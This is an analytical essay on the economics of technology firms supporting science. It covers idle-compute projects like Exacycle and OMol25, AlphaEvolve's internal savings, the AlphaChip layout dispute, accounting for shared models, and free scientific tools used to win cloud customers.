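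| Job, without checkpoints | Chance of finishing uninterrupted |
|---|---|
| One machine for one hour | 98% |
| One machine for 100 hours | 13% |
| 1,000 machines together for one hour | About 1 in 600 million |

Checkpoints reduce the loss, but saving and reloading take time, and some programs are hard to save partway through. In *Unlocking unallocated cloud capacity for long, uninterruptible workloads*, Agarwal, Noghabi and colleagues found that such programs ran much more slowly on machines whose spare capacity kept changing.

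### Whether idle computers are free

The case for giving idle machines to scientists rests on four claims:

1. The firm would have bought the same machines without the science.
2. Nobody else would have paid for the idle hours or made good use of them.
3. The science does not disturb the firm's main services.
4. The result is worth more to the firm than the extra electricity and staff time.

If all four are true, even a small return justifies the work.

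A company has already paid for the servers that sit idle on any given night. Over several years, though, it can buy fewer machines if it learns to fill quiet hours with its own work. It may also find more capacity to sell. *What Are You (M)Waiting For* (2026) describes how a cloud operator changed its handling of idle moments on about 3.2 million processors, which let it offer customers about 600,000 more virtual processors.

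Cloud companies already sell computing time that they can interrupt. *Memory-Harvesting VMs in Cloud Platforms*, by Fuerst, Novakovic and colleagues, describes "Spot" machines, which customers rent knowing that the provider can take them back for higher-priority work. In 2016, *Transient Guarantees* put the discount for such machines at about 70 to 90 per cent, so a machine that normally rents for 10 cents an hour would bring in 1 to 3 cents, if anyone wanted it. The company's own teams may also want it, since Facebook built Optimus partly to meet the needs of a fast-growing business.

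Disruption to the main services is less of a problem because the scheduler can stop scientific jobs whenever customers need the machines. Engineers have to build and maintain the scheduling software, though products may use the same tools.

The fourth claim is harder to establish. Idle computers make research cheaper, but the firm still has to benefit from the finding, from hiring or from its reputation. They also save little when the main cost of the research is salaries. Suppose the accounting software company charges its number theorists 500,000 dollars a year for time on its servers, and includes that charge in the group's 10-million-dollar cost. If they use only hours that nobody else wants, and the extra electricity and upkeep come to 100,000 dollars, the group costs 400,000 dollars less than the accounts show, but the company still has to justify 2.1 million dollars.

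### Google's Exacycle

In April 2011 Google offered university scientists a billion core-hours of computing time. The announcement, *1 billion core-hours of computational capacity for researchers* (Belov and Konerding, 2011), invited applications from full-time faculty anywhere in the world. Up to ten would receive at least 100 million core-hours each and work at a Google office. Their calculations would run on Exacycle, a system that found unused capacity in Google's ordinary data centres.

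One part of Exacycle sent each task to a group of machines, another chose a machine within the group, and a third ran the task there. A typical task used about one core and one gigabyte of memory for no more than an hour. Small tasks were easier to place. Hellerstein and colleagues reported 13 times as many openings for a task that needed one core and 4 gigabytes as for one that needed four cores and 32 gigabytes. More important work often interrupted the tasks, and Exacycle ran them again.

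By early February 2012 the visiting scientists had completed 58 million tasks. Exacycle was using about 2.7 million core-hours a day, equivalent to 112,500 cores running around the clock. At that rate a billion core-hours would last about a year. The projects included work on antibiotic resistance, a search for drug molecules and simulations to help design a large telescope. Google chose the projects for their potential to produce major scientific results, and one of its measures of success was publication in journals such as *Science* and *Nature*.

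In one project, researchers studied how drugs affect the beta-2 adrenergic receptor as it switches between inactive and active shapes. The receptor is a protein in cell membranes that plays a part in asthma, and at least a third of drugs act on receptors in its family. Kohlhoff, Shukla and colleagues published the results in *Nature Chemistry* in January 2014, as *Cloud-based simulations on Google Exacycle reveal ligand modulation of GPCR activation pathways*.

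A simulation of this kind calculates the forces on nearly 60,000 atoms, moves each atom very slightly, and repeats the process trillions of times. One core took about a day to simulate half a nanosecond, so a full millisecond would have taken about 5,500 years. Adding machines doesn't solve the problem directly, because each step depends on the one before.

The researchers instead ran tens of thousands of separate simulations, with average lengths of 5 to 12.5 nanoseconds. Even a 5-nanosecond run needed about 240 core-hours, so they split it into a chain of tasks, each continuing where the last had stopped. After each round, they picked new starting shapes from those the receptor had already reached.

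They then sorted the shapes into 3,000 groups and estimated how often the receptor moved from one group to another. If some runs show it going from shape A to shape B, and others from B to C, a statistical model called a Markov state model can estimate how long it takes to get from A to C, even if no single run shows the whole change. This allowed the researchers to study changes that take far longer than the time covered by any of their simulations.

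The runs simulated 2.15 milliseconds in total and suggested that the receptor can switch on by several routes, with different drugs favouring different routes. When the researchers tested known compounds against the receptor's in-between shapes, they picked out the real drugs better than with the two shapes already known from experiments. At its peak, Exacycle simulated 80 microseconds a day, compared with up to 16.4 for Anton, a supercomputer designed for this kind of work.

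Google donated 450 million core-hours to the project. *Science In The Cloud* (Hellerstein, 2012), a set of slides, gives a price of $4,828.85 an hour for about 50,000 cores rented from Amazon, or almost 10 cents per core-hour. The donation would have cost about $43 million at that price, or $4 million to $13 million with the usual discount for interruptible machines.

Google probably gave up much less than that, because it did not launch Compute Engine, its service for renting out virtual machines, until 2012. Scientists could already rent computers on this scale elsewhere. Bio-IT World's *Meet Tanuki, a 10,000-core Supercomputer in the Cloud* (2011) described a 10,000-core cluster on Amazon's machines in the same month as Google's offer. Google was already thinking about customers too, since Google (2011) suggested in its announcement that Exacycle might later help companies with genetics,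 finance and film effects. Once Compute Engine gave it a way to sell the hours, giving them away became more expensive.

The project was still useful to science in 2024, when *A Study on the Robustness and Stability of Explainable Deep Learning* used the same simulations to test methods for explaining AI predictions. The benefit to Google is much less clear. Its engineers had to get the system working, and Hellerstein's slides label one stage of the receptor project "Exacycle Unstable". Google may have learned from this how to run scientific work for paying customers, though it could also have learned that by serving them.

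### Open Molecules 2025

Meta used spare capacity on a larger scale. On 14 May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, released Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a collection of more than 100 million calculations about molecules. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as over 140 million.

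The calculations use density functional theory, a method for working out how electrons are distributed in a molecule. It gives the molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which help chemists predict how a battery fluid will react or how a drug will bind to its target. The method is slow because the computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule with twice as many takes about eight times as long. An AI model trained on enough of these results can make similar predictions 10,000 times faster.

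Earlier collections mostly covered molecules of 20 to 30 atoms made from a handful of elements. OMol25 includes 83 elements and molecules of up to 350 atoms. In slides also titled *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, Samuel Blau of Berkeley Lab compares OMol25 with the chemistry datasets Meta had released since 2020.

| Dataset | Subject | Calculations | Core-hours |
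|---|---|---|---|
| OC20 and OC22 | Catalysts | 230 million | About 400 million |
| ODAC23 | Porous materials | 29 million | About 400 million |
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | Over 100 million | About 400 million |
| OMol25 | Molecules | Over 140 million | 6.6 billion |

Meta's researchers ran the calculations "when a part of the world was asleep" and not browsing Instagram and Facebook, according to Berkeley Lab's *Computational Chemistry Unlocked* (2025). Levine and colleagues wrote that nearly all the calculations ran on servers that Meta could reclaim at any time and that "would otherwise have been sitting idle".

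Both statements come from people involved in the project, but they fit what is known about Meta's data centres. Meta's products share a pool of servers, so machines that Instagram doesn't need at night can do other work. The calculations were also suited to being interrupted because none depended on another. But they averaged roughly 45 core-hours each, far more than an Exacycle task, and the researchers had trouble handling half-finished calculations when Meta took servers back.

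The first paper by outside scientists to use the data appeared 25 days after the release, and by October 2026 *Zatom-2* (2026) was training a model on both OMol25 and OMat24. Meta sells neither drugs nor batteries, and it gave the data away under a licence that allows commercial use, so nearly all the direct value goes to others.

### What six billion core-hours cost

Berkeley Lab said OMol25 took six billion CPU hours, slightly less than the later figure of 6.6 billion. Six billion core-hours would keep about 685,000 cores busy for a year. How much Meta gave up by using them for OMol25 depends on what else it could have done with them.

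| Way of pricing a core-hour | Price per core-hour | Six billion core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (5 watts per core, 6 cents per kilowatt-hour) | 0.03 cents | 1.8 million dollars |
| Assumed interruptible price | 1 cent | 60 million dollars |
| Amazon's ordinary price in Hellerstein's slides | 9.7 cents | 580 million dollars |

The assumed price of 1 cent is about 90 per cent below the Amazon figure, at the low end of the price range for interruptible machines. The 580 million would be the wrong comparison for any firm, because customers pay the full price for uninterruptible machines.

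If Meta could have sold all the hours at 1 cent, using them for chemistry cost it 60 million dollars. If the servers would have stood idle, it cost only the electricity, and slightly less than 1.8 million of that, because idle servers use some power too. Between these extremes:

cost of computing = share that would have sold × sale price + share left idle × electricity

If a tenth of the hours would have been sold, the cost is 7.6 million dollars, with 6 million in lost sales and 1.6 million for electricity. If half would have been sold, the cost is 30.9 million. So even a modest chance of selling the capacity adds more to the cost than electricity does.

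The right figure for Meta in 2023–25 was probably close to 1.8 million, because the company had no cloud business. To sell the hours, it would have had to find customers, bill them and keep their programs away from its users' data. Tang also notes that Meta uses a single type of server for ordinary work, while public clouds have to offer many types. Amazon or Microsoft would have had to count far more of the 60 million, though putting 685,000 extra cores on the market might have lowered the price.

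If another team at Meta would have used the same servers, for example to improve advertising, Meta gave up whatever that work was worth. The researchers said the servers would have sat idle, which suggests that this was uncommon.

Staff may have cost more than power. Ten Meta employees co-wrote the paper, and the project took about a year and a half. If each spent half their time on it and cost 600,000 dollars a year to employ, their work cost 4.5 million dollars. Public money paid for some of the work at Berkeley Lab, so Meta did not bear the whole expense. On these assumptions, Meta needed a little over 6 million dollars in benefits from hiring, reputation or anything else to break even. A widely used dataset could plausibly have been worth that much to Meta, but a value of 64.5 million dollars would be much harder to defend.

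### AI chips and ordinary processors in 2026

Demand for AI services also falls at night, but AI companies have other uses for the chips that train and run their models. Dorsey and Kafonek (2026), in *Borrowing the Night*, describe how Runway, which makes video-generating AI, moves chips from customers' requests to its own research overnight and returns them before the morning peak. An outside chemist who wanted to use the chips overnight would be competing with Runway's researchers.

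If a company has 10,000 AI chips that its customers don't need for eight hours a night, it has 29 million spare chip-hours a year. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour, they are worth 58 million dollars. The electricity, at one kilowatt per chip and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs less than 2 million dollars. These totals are close to those for OMol25, but the company is much more likely to have a use or a buyer for these hours.

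Meta may soon sell its excess AI computing. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company was building a cloud business to do so, according to The Next Web's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, confirmed about a week later that Meta was exploring the idea, as Dina (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg*. Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), in *Meta Compute*, disputed that Meta had too much capacity, pointing out that it had contracted for more than 5 gigawatts in six months. Either way, Meta has other uses for the chips besides science, because its own teams want them if they are scarce and it can rent them out if it has too many.

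Ordinary processors are a better source of spare capacity than AI chips, because demand for them still falls at night and companies still build for the evening peak. The receptor simulations and the calculations for OMol25 both ran on ordinary processors. But a growing share of the science that technology companies fund, including mathematics done by AI agents, needs AI chips. Training models on data like OMol25 also needs AI chips, even if idle ordinary processors produced the data. If Meta's cloud business ever rents out Meta's ordinary servers as well, another dataset the size of OMol25 could cost the company much closer to 60 million dollars than to 1.8 million.

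## Sharing infrastructure between science and products

Once a company has written a program or developed a method, its chemists and its advertising engineers can both use it all day, whereas only one of them can use a given processor at any moment.

Economies of scope exist when one organisation can do two things together for less than it would cost to do each alone:

cost of both together < cost of science alone + cost of products alone

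The economists John Panzar and Robert Willig introduced the term "economies of scope" in the 1970s. An airline has economies of scope when it carries freight beneath its passengers, because one aircraft and one crew serve both. Suppose a technology company would pay $30 million for a software system for its scientists and $50 million for a separate one for its product teams. If one system costing $60 million would suit both, sharing it would save $20 million.

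Sharing infrastructure means that the company builds or buys something that both its scientists and its product teams need. Both can use it even when every machine is busy, whereas with spare compute the scientists get only what the products leave over.

A company gets an indirect return on speculative science when its product teams use a tool that came out of it. The science also costs less when scientists use tools that the company built for its products.

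### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error, has been useful for both science and products. It grew out of FunSearch, which the laboratory published in December 2023. FunSearch had produced new results on cap sets, a problem in pure mathematics, and better rules for packing items into bins, but it could change only one short function and needed millions of attempts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the newer system can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of attempts.

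The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an automatic test that gives any version a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
2. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.
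3. The system runs each new version and scores it, starting with easy cases so that it can drop bad versions early.
4. The results go into the database, which keeps a varied set of programs as well as the best ones, since a different approach may lead to something better later.

The test protects AlphaEvolve from language models' mistakes, because a program that doesn't work gets a bad score. It also limits what AlphaEvolve can do, since the system can't quickly score an idea that takes a laboratory experiment to judge.

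Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it for about 20 per cent. One problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49.

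### What Google saved

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, including its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it designs for AI. The last row of the table comes from Google DeepMind's project update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and the other rows come from Novikov and colleagues.

| System | What changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | The rule for choosing a machine for each job | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
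| Gemini training | How TPUs split up large matrix multiplications | 23% faster calculation, 1% less training time |
| Running a Transformer model | Low-level code for the attention step | 32% faster attention step |
| TPU circuit | Removal of unnecessary bits | Smaller circuit, though other software also found the change |
| Spanner, a database | How it reorganises stored data | 20% less data written per request |

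The scheduling rule is only a few lines long. Let *c* be the processing power a job needs, divided by what a machine has free, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. The scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

If a job needs two cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with four free cores and 16 gigabytes has *c* and *m* both equal to 0.5, so it scores −3. A machine with four free cores and 80 gigabytes scores −5.8. Putting the job on the second machine would leave 72 gigabytes of memory with only two cores to use it, and much of that memory might be stranded. The last two terms penalise this kind of imbalance.

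Google tested the rule on a simulator and then measured its effect across its data centres, which makes the 0.7 per cent more convincing than a laboratory result. If a company spends 20 billion dollars a year on computing, 0.7 per cent is worth up to 140 million dollars a year, if it would otherwise have bought the extra capacity.

The Gemini figures show that a large improvement to one part can have a small effect on the whole. Speeding up a calculation by 23 per cent cuts its running time by about 19 per cent. If that shortened training by 1 per cent, the calculation had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. On a training run that costs 1 billion dollars, the saving would still be about 10 million dollars.

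### The dispute over chip layouts

In 2016 DeepMind announced that its neural networks, trained on sensor readings, had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. Google's attempt to use AI to lay out chips was more controversial.

Engineers designing a chip have to decide where to put its large blocks, such as memory. A poor layout needs longer wires, which can slow the chip or make it use more power. In 2021 Google researchers published a layout method in *Nature*. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. DeepMind had used the same general approach to play the board game Go. The program, later named AlphaChip, places blocks one at a time and then receives a score based on a quick estimate of wire length and crowding. The researchers said it took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as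 or better than those of human engineers.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPUs, 15 in another and 25 in a third. It also describes a 2020 test in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks without knowing how each was made. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. The programs' licences forbid public comparisons, so outsiders can't check the details.

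Markov (2023) argued in *The False Dawn* that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some setbacks so that it doesn't get stuck. Markov relied on two earlier evaluations. Goldie and colleagues replied that he had helped write one of them without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They said that in the other evaluation, AlphaChip had not practised on earlier chips, had too little computing power and stopped training too soon. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in 2024 that upheld the AlphaChip paper.

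Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, who ran that second evaluation, then repeated their tests to answer these objections. For the latest version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, they used the trained model Google had released, doubled the suggested amount of training and added designs closer to modern chips. They concluded that human designers and simulated annealing still did better while using far less computing.

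Their detailed results are more mixed. On the largest design, AlphaChip scored better than simulated annealing on the quick estimate in all three chip technologies tested. But it took 90 to 113 hours with eight graphics processors, while annealing took 10 to 12 hours with none. A commercial program took one to two hours and needed less wire in the finished layout than either. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang et al., 2025) tested six AI methods on 20 circuits and also reported unsatisfactory final results.

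Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, because Google would have little reason to put bad layouts in chips that its whole AI business depends on. It is weaker evidence that the layouts are better than those Google could have got from other software. Google has not released everything needed to repeat the original work, and AlphaChip may do better on Google's chips than on public test designs. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Google benefited, but it is unclear how much Google gained over a cheaper alternative.

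In 2022, Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* reported that the dispute threatened the reputation of Google's research among academics.

### Whether product engineers would have found the same savings

The TPU circuit in the table fails the test of additionality, because ordinary design software later found the same unnecessary bits independently. Scheduling is a stronger case, because at least one more direct attempt did less well. Google had also considered a rule based on reinforcement learning, but chose AlphaEvolve's because it performed better and engineers could read and correct the code.

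The timing also suggests that the earlier research helped. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the scheduling rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025, so Google must have adopted it within about five months of publishing FunSearch. Assigning jobs to machines is a form of bin packing, one of the problems researchers had used FunSearch on. But bin packing has obvious practical uses, so this link doesn't show that the work on cap sets was necessary.

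Google engineers later built a tool aimed directly at a product. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that write kernels, the small programs that carry out heavily used calculations on a chip. For eight calculations used in real AI models, human-written kernels were on average 2.02 times as fast as the original code, and MaxKernel's were 2.32 times as fast, or about 15 per cent faster than the human ones.

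MaxKernel shows that engineers can make such gains without working on open mathematical problems. But it came more than a year after AlphaEvolve and used a newer Gemini model, and Google DeepMind thanked Julian Walker, a MaxKernel co-author, in its 2025 announcement. MaxKernel therefore can't show what the engineers would have built in 2024 without AlphaEvolve.

Outside researchers have also questioned how much AlphaEvolve's elaborate search adds. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked a Gemini model for a batch of programs, showed it some of those that ran, and asked for more. With a budget of 20 dollars per problem, this method matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. They used a later version of Gemini than AlphaEvolve had, which may explain part of the result. On the touching spheres problem, the simple method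 reached 438, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593.

Gideoni and colleagues found that stating a problem well often mattered more than the search method. For one problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem, all three methods they tried reached 0.3482.

Simple sampling did much worse on chip code. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini for 100 attempts at each of 50 kernels, it produced working versions of only 10. MaxKernel, which repeatedly tested and corrected its code, produced working versions of all 50. Feedback from real chips seems to have been essential, and product engineers had good reason to collect it.

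This evidence supports crediting AlphaEvolve with real savings, but it doesn't support attributing much of those savings to the mathematics. The mathematical problems were a good way to develop and test a general tool, but engineers could have tested it on scheduling and chip code instead.

Even if they would have found the same improvement eventually, finding it sooner is valuable:

additional benefit = yearly saving × years gained

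At 140 million dollars a year, a two-year lead is worth 280 million and a three-month lead 35 million. A company would also have to allow for competitors copying a published method. A free system built on similar principles, CodeEvolve, had appeared by October 2025. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. A company that had waited could have used such a system for little more than the cost of running it, but it would have missed the savings Google made in the meantime.

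### Using commercial tools for science

Google develops Gemini mainly for products such as its chatbot and search engine, but scientists can use the same models. Google DeepMind said it could set up most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments in hours. The 20-dollar budgets in the study by Gideoni and colleagues suggest that some problems cost very little to work on once a capable model exists.

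Google DeepMind's 2026 update gives examples from other fields:

- In genetics, AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent.
- For electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable plan for power flows from 14 to over 88 per cent.
- It improved the overall accuracy of predictions of natural disasters, including floods and wildfires, by 5 per cent.
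- In quantum computing, it suggested circuits for simulating molecules that had a tenth of the error of earlier designs.

In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* reported that teams of Gemini 4 agents had made some quantum operations up to 290 times more efficient. The work could be useful in nuclear fusion, chemistry and drug development.

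These figures come from Google and cover selected successes. They measure improvements to calculations, which may be some way from a practical benefit. Kohli, a Google executive, described the electricity result as a demonstration in simulations. The DNA result is closer to use because it helps PacBio, which makes sequencing instruments, analyse genetic data more accurately.

The extra cost isn't always trivial either. Novikov and colleagues say it is feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on testing a single program. Testing 1,000 programs that thoroughly would take 100,000 hours and cost $200,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Sharing also does little to reduce the time needed from experts. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made new discoveries, and advised on how to state them.

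### How to charge science for a shared model

Training a model that serves both science and products is a joint cost, which the company can't trace to either use alone. Suppose a model costs 1 billion dollars to train and another 500 million to run over its lifetime. Science uses 1 per cent of the running time, which costs 5 million, and brings the company indirect returns of 8 million. The science appears to gain 3 million if the company counts only the running cost, but to lose 7 million if it also assigns science 1 per cent of the training cost.

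| What the company charges to science | Cost | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of training, plus running costs | 15 million | Loss of 7 million |
| Running costs only | 5 million | Gain of 3 million |
| Nothing | 0 | Gain of 8 million |

If the company would have trained the same model anyway, it should count only the running costs when deciding whether to do the science. Cancelling the science would save 5 million dollars but lose 8 million, leaving the company 3 million worse off. The first method adds 10 million for training, which the company would spend either way. Counting no costs at all is also misleading, unless the running costs are close to zero, as they can be on idle machines.

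This reasoning has limits, because if every user paid only running costs, nobody would pay for the training. Together, the uses must bring in enough to cover the full 1.5 billion dollars. Science may also add costs of its own. If the company spends an extra 20 million dollars on training to make the model better at biology, and no product needs that ability, the whole 20 million is a cost of the science.

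Small projects can also add up. A project that uses 1 per cent of the running time on the company's machines may fit without new hardware, but twenty such projects would use a fifth of that time. The company would probably have to buy more chips, and it should then charge that cost to the projects.

A company also has to use the same reasoning for benefits as for costs. Suppose a tool like AlphaEvolve costs 30 million dollars to develop and saves 140 million in data centres, and using it on mathematics costs another 1 million. If the company would have built the tool for its data centres anyway, the mathematics costs only 1 million, but the company can't count the 140 million as a benefit of the mathematics. If the tool would not have existed without the mathematical research, the company can credit the research with the savings but must also charge it the 30 million. An executive who charges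 the mathematics 1 million and credits it with 140 million is combining the cost from the first case with the benefit from the second.

The accounting software company can apply this to its number theorists, who wrote a program for exact arithmetic that its product engineers now use to avoid rounding errors in large accounts. A similar program from another supplier would cost 400,000 dollars a year, and adapting and maintaining the mathematicians' version costs 100,000. The company can credit the group with 300,000 dollars, which leaves 1.8 million of the group's cost to justify.

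## Bringing customers to the cloud through science

Google first used AlphaEvolve on its own research and data centres. On 9 July 2026 it opened the system to every customer of Google Cloud, which rents out its computers (Beyer, 2026). A tool that came out of research can therefore earn money from customers as well as cut the company's own costs.

Cloud recruitment means giving scientists free or subsidised scientific models, data or cloud credits, expecting that they will later rent computers, storage or access to AI models from the firm that provided them.

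### Why a free model can sell computing

Two goods are complements if lowering the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheap printers increase sales of ink, and a free scientific model can increase sales of the computing needed to run it.

Suppose a laboratory needs a $10,000 licence for a cloud company's model and $40,000 of computing to use it. If the project is worth $45,000 to the laboratory, the laboratory won't go ahead. If the company gives the model away, the laboratory will go ahead and rent $40,000 of computing from the company, which earns $12,000 at a 30 per cent profit margin. But the company also loses $10,000 from every laboratory that would have paid for the licence. If there are 100 of those, it needs at least 84 new laboratories to earn more than it loses.

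A release that costs $20 million to produce needs about $67 million of additional cloud spending at the same margin, because 30 per cent of 67 million is roughly 20 million. In full, the condition is:

users' spending on computing × share spent on the firm's cloud × share that is additional × profit margin ≥ cost of the release

The accounting software company can try this on a small scale. It gives away its number theorists' program for exact arithmetic, which works most easily with the company's online accounting service. Customers who mention the program bring in $1 million a year, but half of that would have come in anyway. At a 30 per cent margin, the other $500,000 yields $150,000 in profit, and supporting the free program costs $50,000. The company can therefore credit the group with $100,000, which leaves $1.7 million of the group's cost to justify.

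### What is free and what costs money

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched Bio Discovery in April 2026 to help scientists design antibodies, proteins that can be used as drugs. Two months later Microsoft opened Discovery to all organisations. Its AI agents help researchers form hypotheses and run simulations. The prices in the table come from AWS's *Amazon Bio Discovery Pricing* and Licensing School's *Microsoft Discovery*, and the companies themselves named the customers listed.

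| Offering | Free | Charged for | Customers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bio Discovery | 5 units of use a month for academics, and a one-month trial for others | $360 to $4,284 a month, with laboratory tests extra | Bayer, Broad Institute, Voyager Therapeutics |
| Microsoft Discovery | Download of a desktop app, though using it requires a GitHub Copilot account | 20 cents per message, with other cloud services extra | GSK, BHP, Syensqo |
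| Nvidia BioNeMo, for biology | Many models and software tools | Chips, and supported software for businesses | Amgen, Genentech |
| Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences | Up to $20,000 of model use for selected researchers, under a 2025 programme | Subscriptions and model use | Sanofi, Novo Nordisk |

One unit covers a run in which five models produce 50 designs, so Amazon's free allowance gives an academic only about 250 designs a month. Amazon reported that its staff and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center used Bio Discovery to design nearly 300,000 antibodies and sent 100,000 of them to a laboratory for testing. At 50 designs per unit and the lowest published rate, a paying customer would owe about $370,000 for that many designs, before testing, although large runs may use fewer units per design. The free plan lets scientists learn the system, but most of the revenue from Bio Discovery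 has to come from large projects.

Subscriptions to Bio Discovery are ordinary product income. About 1,300 customers on the most expensive plan would bring in $67 million a year. Amazon also gains a cloud customer when a subscriber stores data with it or rents its machines for something else.

That further benefit matters more to Microsoft than the message fees, because it would have to sell about 333 million messages at 20 cents each to bring in $67 million. Microsoft bills separately for any other services Discovery uses, according to its pricing page. It wants students and small teams to start with the desktop app and move their projects to the main platform as the work grows. Microsoft quotes enthusiastic customers, but does not give their spending or say whether any of them was new to its cloud.

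InfoQ (2026) reported that Google's launch announcement for AlphaEvolve included no prices, and that every performance figure came from Google or from customers quoted on its blog. Kohli wrote that customers were using the system for drug discovery, supply chains and warehouse design. Google also uses weather science to attract customers, by putting forecasts from its WeatherNext models on its data-analysis service, where customers pay for large searches.

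Quantum computing suits this approach because few laboratories can afford a machine. Amazon's Braket service rents out time on quantum computers built by several other companies. The programming tools are free, but users pay a fee for each task and another for each repetition. Amazon can also sell these users ordinary computing for the rest of the calculation.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, so they benefit when a free scientific tool leads to more use of ChatGPT or Claude. In January 2026 OpenAI released Prism, a free program for writing scientific papers with its models. The company has also offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits. Customers can buy access to Claude directly or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so when Anthropic gains a biologist as a customer, one of those companies may get part of the revenue.

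### Calculating pi as a demonstration

Google has also used a calculation with no practical value to advertise its cloud. In 2019, Google employee Emma Haruka Iwao calculated pi to 31.4 trillion digits. Google's *A recipe for beating the record of most-calculated digits of pi* called this the first pi calculation of that size on a cloud. The record lasted less than a year, according to GeekWire. A Swiss university reached 62.8 trillion digits in 2021, and Iwao (2022) announced 100 trillion in *Even more pi in the sky*.

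The calculation took almost 158 days. One large machine did the arithmetic, but the numbers were far too big for its memory, so it kept moving them to and from 32 storage machines. It read and wrote 82 petabytes, or 82 million gigabytes, in total. Iwao checked the last digits with a different formula, since an undetected error could have ruined five months' work.

Some scientists need machines that can run for months without failing. Iwao presented the record of 100 trillion digits of pi, more than scientists need, as evidence that cloud machines could do this. She also used it to show that connections between machines had sped up from 16 to 100 gigabits a second since 2019. She published the scripts so that customers could set up similar systems.

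The project was cheap advertising. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte per month, renting the 663,000 gigabytes of storage would cost about $345,000 over the period. If the machines and backups brought the total to $500,000, Google needed less than $1.7 million in additional customer spending to break even. Iwao did not say how many customers the project won. Engineers could have learned much the same from an ordinary speed test, but newspapers would not have covered one.

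### Agreements with national laboratories

Companies also offer their tools to government laboratories. Microsoft and the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have connected Discovery to laboratory robots and are looking for materials that would reduce the vanadium needed in large batteries. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to support its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. These were memorandums of understanding, not orders for computing.

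National laboratories are unusual customers for cloud companies because they own some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed with Los Alamos National Laboratory to run one of OpenAI's models on the laboratory's own machine, Venado. OpenAI could gain from that, but no cloud company would be renting computers to the laboratory for the work.

The agreements may be worth more as references. A drug company that worries about confidential data may be reassured that a nuclear weapons laboratory uses the same supplier. Rosenberg similarly argued that companies do basic research partly because it can prove their competence to government buyers. Here, though, the supplier can prove its competence with a commercial model, without paying for speculative science.

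### Free models on rivals' machines

The more freely a company shares a model, the less control it has over where people run it. Google allowed commercial use of AlphaFold 2, and Amazon has offered it as a ready-made service on Amazon's cloud. Scientists who train models on Meta's molecular dataset can likewise rent chips from anyone, and Meta had no cloud service to offer them when it released the data.

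A company's market share gives a rough idea of how much of the computing it might get. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that in 2024 Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic cloud services, such as processing and storage, in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5 to 10 per cent (*Cloud services market investigation*, 2025). The table uses the middle of each range to show how much users would have to spend on computing, across all clouds, to repay a $20 million release.

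| Share of the computing on the firm's cloud | If all of it is additional | If half is additional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (only the firm offers the model) | $67 million | $133 million |
| 35% (like Amazon or Microsoft) | $190 million | $381 million |
| 7.5% (like Google) | $889 million | $1.8 billion |

A company that knows its own model well may attract more than its usual share of cloud customers by making the model easier to run on its cloud, but a smaller cloud still gains much less from an open release than a larger one. Nvidia is in a better position than any of the cloud companies because most AI models run on its chips, whichever cloud people choose.

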